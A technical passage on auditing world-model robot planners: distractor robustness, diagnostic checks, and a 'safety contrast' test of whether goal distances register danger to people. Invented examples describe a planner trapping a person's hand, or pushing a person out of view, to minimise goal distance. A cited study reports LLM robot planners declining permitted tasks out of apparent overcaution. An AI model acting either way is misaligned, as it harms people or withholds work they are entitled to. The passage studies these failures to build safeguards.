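Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so two figures near 80% have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. DINO-WM's losses under the three stronger backgrounds are clear, but its loss under the slight change could be due to chance. So could all five of the bisimulation encoder's changes, which means its −3.1% isn't evidence that altered backgrounds help.

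Training with random backgrounds protected DINO-WM well against mild changes but less well against the large colour gradient, which the training backgrounds didn't include. An auditor who knows what a model was trained on should therefore choose some test changes that its training didn't cover.

A small relative loss can also make a weak planner look good. When Toso and colleagues built their model on SimDINOv2, another pretrained encoder, its success rate fell by an average of only 3.0% in relative terms, but it had succeeded in 40% of unaltered episodes. DINO-WM's success rate fell by 21.5% and still averaged 63% in the altered scenes.

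DINO-WM's success rate fell more on Push-T than in the maze. Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 Push-T samples, and DINO-WM's mean loss in success was 47.6%, compared with 7.8% for the bisimulation model. Moving dots had barely affected DINO-WM in the maze, but on Push-T they cut its success rate by 75%, from 48% to 12%. A planner's tolerance of a distractor in one task is therefore poor evidence of its tolerance in another, particularly if the amount of training data also differs.

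### Objects, patches or one vector

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, August 2026) compares DINO-WM's patch grid and LeWorldModel's single vector with slots, which are vectors that a trained module assigns to separate objects. The paper's own model, SlotContrast-WM, has four slots in Push-T, and its goal distance is the average of the squared distances for the individual slots. If the block has a slot to itself, that slot supplies a quarter of the terms in the distance, however few pixels the block covers.

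Each model was trained on one normal rendering and then tested with one factor changed at a time. The tests recoloured objects or backgrounds, shrank or enlarged objects by half, or added a grey or magenta distractor. A second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, also included tests that varied the light or turned the camera by 5°. Each result averages three random seeds with 50 goals.

When object colours changed in Push-T, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rates, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's fell drastically. A new background colour was difficult for all three. In the cube task, DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change, but LeWorldModel fell almost to the level of random actions when the floor colour or camera angle changed.

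A fall from 94% to between 4% and 20% is hard to call "moderate", but the word fits the 20% baseline and the PointMaze results. DINO-WM probably tolerates new object colours fairly well and is more sensitive to large background changes. The cube results support this less than they seem to, because random actions already succeed 48% of the time in that task.

Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that frozen, pretrained features explain much of the robustness, since DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM both use them and LeWorldModel doesn't. But LeWorldModel also differs from DINO-WM in compressing the whole image into one vector. Testing a model that combines frozen features with a single vector would help separate the two explanations, and a study of moving distractors includes such a test.

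### Distractors that resemble the target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added one to eight moving distractors to three tasks. They cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into the image, so a Push-T scene might contain nine T-shaped blocks. The pasted objects are not part of the simulation. The real block, the actions and the goal stay the same, so the number of distractors can be varied on its own.

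Their model, ConfigWM, receives a short text naming the target, such as "red ball", and builds its embedding around that object. They compared it with LeWorldModel and with DINOv2-WM, which keeps DINOv2 frozen but compresses its patches into a vector of 192 numbers. In the tests below, the world models had trained only on scenes without distractors. Each cell gives the success rates with 0, 1 and 8 distractors.

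| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel | DINOv2-WM | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 30% | 100 / 73 / 50% | 98 / 47 / 41% | 97 / 98 / 97% |
| Push-T | 4% | 81 / 22 / 3% | 59 / 12 / 2% | 49 / 41 / 37% |
| Cube | 53% | 81 / 45 / 45% | 81 / 54 / 57% | 83 / 74 / 69% |

A single distractor halved DINOv2-WM's success in TwoRoom and removed most of it in Push-T, so frozen features alone don't make a planner robust to distractors. DINO-WM's patch grid may have contributed to its better results in August, but another possible reason is that a second T-shaped block is a harder test than a new colour.

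ConfigWM is far more stable, but it has two advantages. Its encoder had already trained on pairs of cluttered and clean images from these same tasks, at every distractor level. It also has information about which object matters, while the other models have only the goal image, and a picture of nine blocks doesn't show which one the agent should move.

Training with distractors does not reliably improve success. With one distractor, it raised DINOv2-WM's success rate in TwoRoom from 47% to 93% but lowered LeWorldModel's in Push-T from 22% to 4%.

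The cube results need more caution. To add more robot arms, Shen and colleagues tiled several scenes into one image, using a 2 × 2 grid for one to three distractors and a 3 × 3 grid for more. Adding the first distractor also shrinks the real scene to a quarter of the image. LeWorldModel's success falls at that point and then hardly changes, so the smaller view could have caused the drop.

Random actions also distort the comparison of how much success each model keeps. If s₀ is the success rate without distractors, s the rate with them and r the rate for random actions, a fairer measure is

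(s − r) / (s₀ − r).

With eight distractors in the cube task, ConfigWM's success rate falls from 83.3% to 68.7%, so it keeps 82% of its original rate. After subtracting the 53.3% attributed to random successes from both rates, it keeps 51%.

### Why a lower success rate doesn't implicate the distance

Suppose dim light lowers the arm's success from 90% to 40%. The goal distance may be at fault, because in dim light the encoder might embed the mug on the counter closer to the goal photo than the mug on the shelf. But there are other possible causes:

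- The world model may predict badly from an unfamiliar starting embedding, even if the distance would rank the real outcomes correctly.
- The search may be too short or too small. When Toso and colleagues let their model plan ten steps ahead instead of five, its success in the unaltered maze rose from 78% to 88% with the same encoder and the same distance. A scene change that calls for a longer plan could expose this limit.
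- The physics may have changed. All the models in Nazirjonov and colleagues' comparison failed when an object's shape changed, which they attribute to the way it then makes contact with other objects. (PLDM is a partial exception. In the May table, it scored 52% with a differently shaped agent.)

Light doesn't affect how a mug moves, so physics is an unlikely cause in this example. It should be the first cause to check when an object's size, shape or weight changes.

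The bisimulation encoder in *JEPA-Bisim* changes the space in which the planner measures distances and the world model makes its predictions. The better results could come from the change in distances or the change in predictions, so comparing two models doesn't show which is responsible.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. Maes and colleagues measured it for LeWorldModel and PLDM in 256 recordings at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but they largely overlapped between successful and failed plans. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, cause the failures. The world model could still be at fault, though, because even a small error can reverse the order of two candidates that are almost tied.

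### Checks that separate the causes

An auditor can separate the causes by replacing one part of the system at a time with something known to be correct. In a simulator, the auditor tests each replacement in both the normal and the altered scene.

1. **Replay successful actions.** Take an action sequence that put the mug on the shelf in the normal scene and run it in the altered one. If it no longer works, the physics has changed.
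2. **Score true outcomes.** For every candidate, run the actions in a copy of the simulator, render the result and encode it. The planner then uses its normal distance on real outcomes instead of predicted ones. If success recovers, the world model was at fault.
3. **Match the goal photo to the scene.** Retake the photo in dim light and repeat step 2. If success recovers now, the cause was the mismatch between the photo and the scene. If it stays low, the distance may be uninformative in dim light even when both images match.
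4. **Replace the distance with the true state.** Score each simulated outcome by how far the mug really is from its place. This removes the encoder as well. If success is still low, the search or the physics is responsible.

These invented results show how to read the checks together:

| Outcomes | Score | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted | goal distance | 90% | 40% |
| simulated | goal distance | 94% | 46% |
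| simulated | goal distance, photo taken in the same light | 94% | 90% |
| simulated | mug's true distance from its place | 96% | 96% |

The last row rules out the search and the physics as causes of the failure in dim light. Removing prediction errors gains only 6 points, but retaking the goal photo in dim light gains another 44, so most of the failure comes from comparing a dim scene with a bright photo.

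Before recommending a new photo, one more run is needed with the normal world model and the retaken photo, as the robot would use them. If success reaches 88%, the new photo is enough. If it reaches only 55%, the world model also predicts badly in dim light, and the mismatch had hidden this. Because two faults can hide each other, a part may be faulty even if replacing it alone brings no improvement.

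Retaking the photo doesn't help in the same way when distractors move. The goal images that Shen and colleagues show also contain the distractors, but an object that keeps moving will rarely be where it was in the photo. For step 3, the auditor should instead render the outcomes and the goal with the distractor in the same place.

These checks need little new code in stable-worldmodel. Its planners get each candidate's cost from a single function, `get_cost`, so the auditor can replace that function and leave the search alone. But with 30 rounds of 300 candidates, two plans per episode and 50 episodes, step 2 needs 900,000 rendered images, which would take more than ten days at one second per image. A lighter version saves one batch of 300 candidates per scene and compares how they rank by predicted goal distance, true goal distance and the mug's real position.

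A real robot can't try 300 candidate plans, but it can carry out the chosen plan and one or two alternatives from the same start. Photographs of the results show whether the distance ranks the plans correctly. Zeng and colleagues did a similar check in simulation by replaying individual failures.

The auditor can keep the world model's predictions and replace only the distance by using a probe to decode the mug's position from the predicted embeddings, as Singh did in TwoRoom. The probe's training images should include dim scenes, or a probe failure could look like a fault in the world model.

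Changing a single input can also be informative if the auditor knows what that input affects. Shen and colleagues gave ConfigWM the name of the wrong object and kept everything else the same. Average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions. Planning clearly depends on the text, but the text shapes both the goal distance and the embeddings from which the world model predicts, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the fall.

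### When success stays high despite a faulty distance

A planner can also pass a distractor benchmark even if irrelevant changes in the scene strongly affect its goal distance. DINO-WM's success in the maze fell only from 80% to 78% when coloured dots moved around, but the dots may still have changed the distance. The ball can't touch the dots, so their positions at any given moment are the same for every action sequence the planner tries. They may add about the same displacement to every outcome, which can leave the ranking unchanged.

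This protection disappears when the agent can affect the distractor, for example when the arm can push the bowl off the shelf to match the goal photo. Benchmarks whose distractors are dots that nothing can touch, or objects pasted into the image, can't be used to detect this behaviour. The auditor needs a distractor that the arm can reach and physically move.

Loose success criteria can also hide a planner's response to a scene change. In the cube task that Nazirjonov and colleagues used, an episode succeeds if the cube ends within 4 cm of its target, wherever the arm is, so a light change that adds 2 cm of error would often leave the result unchanged. Recording the final error in centimetres reveals such losses, as does recording the time taken to reach the goal, which stable-worldmodel reports for successful episodes.

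A robot may also use the distance to decide when to stop, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Suppose the arm stops once the distance falls below 30. With the mug in place, the distance is 5 in full light and 45 in dim light. If dim light affects all candidates equally, the arm still puts the mug in the right place and the benchmark counts a success. In use, however, the robot would never detect that it had finished, because the distance would stay above 30.

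A benchmark that checks only whether the mug is on the shelf counts an attempt as a success even if the bowl ended up on the floor. An auditor should therefore log the goal distance in successful episodes too, and record what happened to everything else in the scene.

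## Testing the response to a person's presence, pose and safety

Suppose someone is standing at the shelf while the arm carries the mug towards it. The goal distance might change because a person is there, because of the person's pose, or because the person is in danger. An auditor has to test these separately, since the distance can change a lot when a person appears in the picture but hardly at all when the gripper is about to crush their fingers.

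Danger is the hardest of these to test because it depends on the person's position relative to everything else. A hand resting on the shelf is safe if the gripper comes down 5 cm to its left, but not if it comes down on the hand. In an image 256 pixels wide that shows 1.5 metres of kitchen, 5 cm is less than 9 pixels, or about half of one patch in a 16 × 16 grid. A person stepping back from the counter changes far more of the image, often without changing the danger.

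Scoring only the final predicted embedding, as DINO-WM does, can also miss a collision earlier in the plan. If the gripper strikes a person's hand halfway through and the person pulls away, the last frame may look the same as if nothing had happened. Even a perfect encoder would then give both outcomes the same distance to the goal.

### The nearest published measurement

No published study appears to have measured how a planner's goal distance changes with a person's safety. The closest evidence concerns events that can't be undone and involves no people. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) used four small simulated tasks in which a cup can tip over, an agent can walk off a cliff, a box can get stuck against a wall, or a pole can fall.

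Hu trained a small encoder with LeWorldModel's method on 50,000 random steps per task, then checked whether irreversible steps moved the embedding further than ordinary ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen irreversible step moves the embedding further than a randomly chosen ordinary step, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.58 for the cup, 0.45 for the cliff, 0.59 for the box and 0.39 for the pole. Tipping the cup over did not reliably move the embedding further than sliding it.

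This affected planning. With goals 40 steps away, the LeWorldModel planner failed in 54% of cup trials and 42% of cliff trials even when exact simulation replaced the world model's predictions, so the distance caused these failures. An agent that took whichever step brought it closest to a goal on the far side of the cliff fell in 64% of runs.

Hu's own training method brings two states close together if one often follows the other in the recordings, and it scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the same test. But it learns that tipping is irreversible by training on recordings of cups that tip over and stay down, and nobody can collect thousands of recorded injuries to train a kitchen robot the same way. Many injuries also heal, so a measure of what can't be undone would miss some harm. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and a large frozen encoder might do better or worse.

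### What frozen encoders contain about people

Probes suggest that a lack of information about people in the encoder is not the main reason a distance might fail to reflect danger. Information that a probe can recover may still have little effect on the distance.

Encoders retain the presence of a hand very well. To recover hands from first-person video, *V-JEPA Hand* (2026) adds a trained network to V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC. With the encoder frozen, the hand detection scores were between 0.989 and 0.999, within 0.001 of the scores when the encoder was trained further.

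Posture is harder to recover. Shkolnikov (2026) fitted linear probes to frozen features from fourteen networks to predict how far each finger was bent in images of hands. Five encoders, including DINOv3, reached an R² of about 0.55, and DINOv2 reached 0.52, so these probes left nearly half of the variation unexplained. The best probe had an average error of 6.1°.

For head pose, how the patches were combined mattered more than which encoder was used. When Shkolnikov averaged DINOv2's patch vectors before fitting the probe, R² was 0.53. With attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each patch, it rose to 0.89. The gain was largest for roll, the sideways tilt of the head, where R² rose from 0.05 to 0.78. The faces filled only part of each picture, and a plain average mixes their patches with the background. Attention pooling did not help on tightly cropped pictures of objects.

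Shkolnikov also removed patches to test whether the information about head pose is concentrated in a few of them. Removing the 100 most strongly activated patches lowered DINOv3's R² for head pose by 0.126, but removing 100 random patches lowered it by 0.107, so this test adds little evidence. The gain from attention pooling is better evidence.

A planner that averages its patches could lose the tilt of a head in the same way. DINO-WM compares patches one by one, so a change in the head's patches affects the distance, but only through a few of its 196 terms. Neither kind of planner learns to give those patches more weight.

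Gaze may matter too, since a person who is watching the arm can move away. DINOv3 had an R² of 0.79 for gaze direction, and DINOv2's was 0.21 lower. All these figures are probably higher than the encoders in current planners would reach, because Shkolnikov used the best layer of each network and a version of DINOv2 with 1,024 numbers per patch. DINO-WM uses a version with 384.

Training an encoder specifically on people makes less difference than one might expect. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) continued training V-JEPA 2.1 on videos and photographs of people, then compared the result with other frozen encoders. Body pose here means locating joints, and re-identification means finding other photographs of the same person.

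| Encoder | Body pose (average precision) | Re-identification (mean average precision) | Two-person actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapiens2, trained on images of people | 0.591 | 0.452 | not tested |
| DINOv3 | 0.564 | 0.515 | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.614 | 0.437 | 79.6% |
| Human-JEPA | 0.620 | 0.464 | 77.5% |

The general video encoder already scored higher than Sapiens2 on pose, although Sapiens2 is 2.7 times as large. Specialising the encoder raised its pose score by only 0.006. It also lowered the score for actions between two people, the measure most relevant to relations, though two training runs differed by nearly as much as the drop.

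The re-identification scores suggest that an encoder may retain a person's identity, and such an encoder may give different goal distances for different people in the same position. An auditor should therefore repeat the tests with several dummies or volunteers who differ in clothing, build and skin colour.

### Responses to visible harm

In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) came closer to testing danger itself. They studied three vision-language-action models, related systems that turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into robot movements. They showed the models frames from about 1,500 generated videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug, starting a fire or stabbing someone. For each step between frames, they measured how unusual the change in the model's internal features was compared with changes in the calm part of the videos.

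In the vision and language parts of the models, this measure peaked when the harm became visible. But harm usually comes with sudden movement, spills or flames. When Vo and Phung compared only frames with similar amounts of motion and appearance change, the difference shrank to about a third of its size. One model, GR00T N1.7, still had significantly unusual features in its language part after they also matched the type of danger and the time into the video. Someone auditing a model without such matching could easily mistake a response to movement for a response to injury.

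They also found that the models' first movement mostly took the gripper towards where the harm had occurred. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not measure how the models move in calm scenes, and the reconstruction of distances excluded most frames from one dataset's "human" category. The models also have no goal image, so the results don't measure distance to one.

### Vision-language models as judges of danger

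Tests show that vision-language models that answer questions about images can easily mistake closeness for danger, although they are a different kind of system from an image-goal planner.

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot and a person share a home, and recorded every contact. They asked three models to say from short clips whether the robot was colliding with the person, colliding with something else or moving safely, and whether a collision was about to happen. The best model's F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers, was 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert.

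The test includes near misses, in which the robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart but don't touch. With all four cameras, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of them, compared with 22% for the expert. In real recordings of a robot among walking people, it did so in 10 of 12 near misses. These scores may be out of date because GPT-5.5 already has successors. Near misses are still a useful control for any system.

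The expert also recognised current collisions better with more camera views, scoring 58% with only the robot's arm camera and a camera on the person's head, and 74% with two outside views added. Wang and colleagues warn that practice may explain part of the gain. Before testing an encoder, an auditor should ask a few people to sort images from the planner's camera by whether the person shown is safe or in danger. If they can't, the robot needs another camera or a depth sensor.

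A model may also rate danger correctly for reasons that have little to do with the person in the picture. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) had three small open models rate the danger in 1,243 photographs from a mobile robot on a four-level scale. Before extra training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The models also drew a box around the person, and the boxes overlapped the true position about equally well whether the danger rating was right (0.204) or wrong (0.215). The correct ratings were based on how close people were, so even a perfect score would have measured how well a model judges proximity.

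*LEASH* (2026) reports that models acting as planners for a robot arm responded differently to simulated and real people. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined the task when a simulated person was present. On the physical robot, every planner except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the arm. The paper tentatively attributes this to built-in safety rules that make the models overly cautious around people. An audit that uses a simulated person may therefore not show how a model responds to a real one.

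### Six scenes with the mug in place and on the counter

The goal distance is computed from images alone, so the auditor can do much of the test without risk. The auditor can switch the arm off, lock it in position and photograph a volunteer's hand near it. Any test with a moving arm requires a dummy or a simulator. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 462 simulated combinations of a hand and a held object, which can stay still or move. Wang and colleagues' simulator includes whole bodies and records contact.

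The auditor defines the path by saving one action sequence that puts the mug on the shelf. A hand is in the path if it is touched when that sequence runs in the simulator. It is beside the path if, once the same hand is moved 5 cm, there is no contact.

| Scene | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| nobody present | a repeat of the same scene | noise |
| person at a distance | nobody present | presence |
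| hand beside the path | an inert object in the same place | whether a hand counts differently from an object |
| hand in the path | hand beside the path | danger, mixed with the hand's position |
| person fallen | person kneeling at the same spot | posture |
| inert object in the path | hand in the path | whether a hand counts differently from an object when something is in the way |

The inert object should match the hand in size, colour and position. If a beige block in the path raises the distance as much as a hand does, the encoder is responding to an object being in the path. The test with a fallen person should also include a kneeling person, because someone kneeling to reach into a low cupboard has an unusual posture too but is safe.

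The auditor photographs each scene twice, once with the mug in place and once with it on the counter. This makes 12 images per kitchen, not counting the additional controls.

The comparison between a hand in the path and a hand beside it still has a flaw, because the hand has moved. A small extension separates the effect of the move from the effect of danger. The auditor puts the hand on the left or the right of the shelf and lowers the gripper on the left or the right. These goal distances are invented:

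| | Gripper on the left | Gripper on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the left | 52 (endangered) | 49 (safe) |
| Hand on the right | 48 (safe) | 47 (endangered) |

With the gripper on the left, the distance is 4 greater for the endangered hand than for the safe one, but most of that comes from the hand being on the left, which raises the distance by 3 on average across the two gripper positions. The endangered scenes average 49.5 and the safe ones 48.5, so the relation between hand and gripper accounts for only 1. Each hand position and each gripper position appears once in each average, so their separate effects cancel. The auditor should repeat the four scenes with the block in place of the hand. If the difference is again 1, the response is probably to two things overlapping in the picture.

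The expected answers for these rows depend on what else protects people. If the robot has no other safeguard, putting a hand in the path must raise the distance by more than completing the entire task lowers it. If a separate system stops the arm, a person's presence, like the lamp and the bowl, should change the distance by no more than 0.3 R.

### The ratio of safety contrast to task contrast

An example with invented numbers shows why the rise has to be so large. The goal photo shows the mug in place and nobody in view. The goal distance is 10 when the task is done and 40 when it is not. A safe person in view adds 6 to the distance, and a person in danger adds 7.

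| | Nobody present | Person safe | Person endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Task undone | 40 | 46 | 47 |

Suppose the planner can either finish the task with a person's hand trapped under the gripper, at a distance of 17 from the goal image, or leave the mug on the counter and the person unharmed, at a distance of 46. It selects the outcome that traps the hand because the distance is smaller.

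The safety contrast is the difference in distance to the goal image between an endangered and a safe person with the task in the same state, 17 − 16 = 1. The task contrast is the difference between the task undone and done with the person equally safe, 46 − 16 = 30. The ratio of the safety contrast to the task contrast is 1/30. If the distance to the goal image fell evenly as the mug travelled 60 cm to the shelf, endangering someone would change it as much as moving the mug 2 cm. The planner would leave the task undone to keep the person safe only if the ratio exceeded 1.

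This ratio doesn't include the response to presence. If a safe person added 600 to the goal distance and an endangered one added 601, the person's presence would account for most of the distance, and a saliency map would probably highlight the whole person. The planner would still choose finishing the task with the person endangered (611) over leaving it undone with the person safe (640).

As with the bowl, a person's presence matters when a plan can change it. In the table, the distance after finishing the task is 16 with a safe person in view and 10 with nobody in view. A plan that pushes the person out of the picture therefore lowers the distance by 6, while the danger adds at most 1. Hiding a hand behind the arm could have a similar effect.

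The safety contrast may depend on whether the mug is in place or on the counter, so the auditor should calculate it in both states and report the lower ratio. The ratio can be negative, which would mean that endangered scenes look closer to the goal than safe ones. The auditor should also report the lowest value for any kitchen or hand position next to the mean.

Noise can also hide a contrast of 1. If the difference between matched safe and endangered scenes has a standard deviation of 2, estimating its mean to within 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 60 independent pairs. Failing to detect a difference with five pairs would be very weak evidence that there is none.

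The ratio compares whole outcomes, but a planner often chooses between plans that differ much less. The auditor can run a saved batch of 300 candidate plans in a simulator with a dummy hand on the shelf and record which ones touch it. Suppose 60 do. If the planner's distance had no connection with contact, about 6 of the 30 plans it keeps would touch the hand. If 15 do, the search is favouring plans that touch the hand, perhaps because the hand is close to the mug's place and good plans all go there. Running the same batch with the block in place of the hand shows whether the planner treats the two differently.

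### A goal photo with a person in it

People often take goal photos in rooms that others are using, and the owner's hand may still be on the shelf. The auditor should make two goal photos that differ only in whether they contain a person, then compare all 12 live images with each. This takes one extra photo and no extra live scenes.

If the photo contains a person, an empty kitchen no longer matches it, and the presence effect and the safety contrast may both change sign. In another invented example, the photo shows the owner's hand next to the mug, where the gripper will come down. With the mug in place, the distance is 10 if a hand is in that spot, 12 if the hand is 5 cm clear of it, and 16 if nobody is there. The safety contrast is then 10 − 12 = −2, so the distance is lower when the hand is under the gripper. With a task contrast of 30, the ratio is −1/15, so the difference is small.

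Retaking the photo without the person would remove this fault. Minimizing the distance would still not favor keeping people safe, because a photo of an empty kitchen contains no information about which ways of sharing the kitchen are dangerous.

### Separate detectors and constraints

The usual alternative is to leave safety out of the goal distance and have a separate component stop the arm or reject dangerous plans. A person's presence is no help as a term in a sum, but it is useful for triggering a stop, because no amount of task progress can outweigh one.

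*Tripwire* (2026) describes such a stop on a real robot. A vision-language model checks about four pictures a second while the robot works. In one trial, a hand reached towards the arm while the robot was hanging up a mug. The check stopped the arm, which resumed after two seconds with no hand in view. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 cm between pictures, so the permitted speed has to allow for the delay.

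A robot that stops for every person is hard to work beside. A geometric constraint can be more selective. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a robot policy without protection completed 62.9% of its test episodes but disturbed a moving hazard in 65.6%, so at least 28.5% of episodes were both completed and unsafe. The proposed shield uses one model to name the hazard, another to locate it, and depth readings to define a region that the arm must not enter.

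Cui and colleagues' results suggest how much exact geometry can help. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects held in a hand, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 51% of trials and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner given the true positions succeeded in 87% and never collided. The planner would do worse on a real robot, which has to estimate those positions.

Similar protection exists for planners built on world models. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the world model frozen and adds two models, one that predicts relative motion and one that recovers unsafe geometry from the current image. A shield uses their output to screen candidate plans. It had success rates of 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% in three sets of tests, with no observed violations. The formal guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to a plan that the robot carries out without replanning, but most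 of these planners replan constantly. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which also pairs a world model with a shield, states that the world model itself provides no safety guarantee.

A simpler idea is to add a second photo, of a hand trapped under the gripper, and reject any plan whose outcome looks similar to it. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of rule in *AnySafe*, using images of other failures. In a simulated driving task, raw embedding similarity gave a false-positive rate of 0.48. Judging by the precision and recall they report, a false positive is an unsafe state that the filter accepts. A small network trained on the car's true positions reduced the rate to 0.08. They also found that raw DINOv2 similarity worked badly for a real arm sweeping objects off a table. The second photo therefore has much the same problem as the first unless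 someone trains the similarity measure.

Other systems use a classifier trained on labelled failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies one to a world model's embedding, and *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) does so for DINO-WM with several encoders. A classifier can respond strongly to a small difference that barely changes the goal distance, but only if the encoder preserves that difference. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same embedding, a filter must accept both or refuse both.

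The auditor can use the images from the six-scene test to find out which case applies. The auditor trains a probe to distinguish endangered hands from safe ones, using the design in which the hand and gripper each take both positions, and tests it on kitchens left out of training. If the probe succeeds while the safety contrast is near zero, a trained filter on the same embedding might work. If the probe also fails, even with plenty of examples, the constraint will probably need a different encoder, another camera or a depth sensor.
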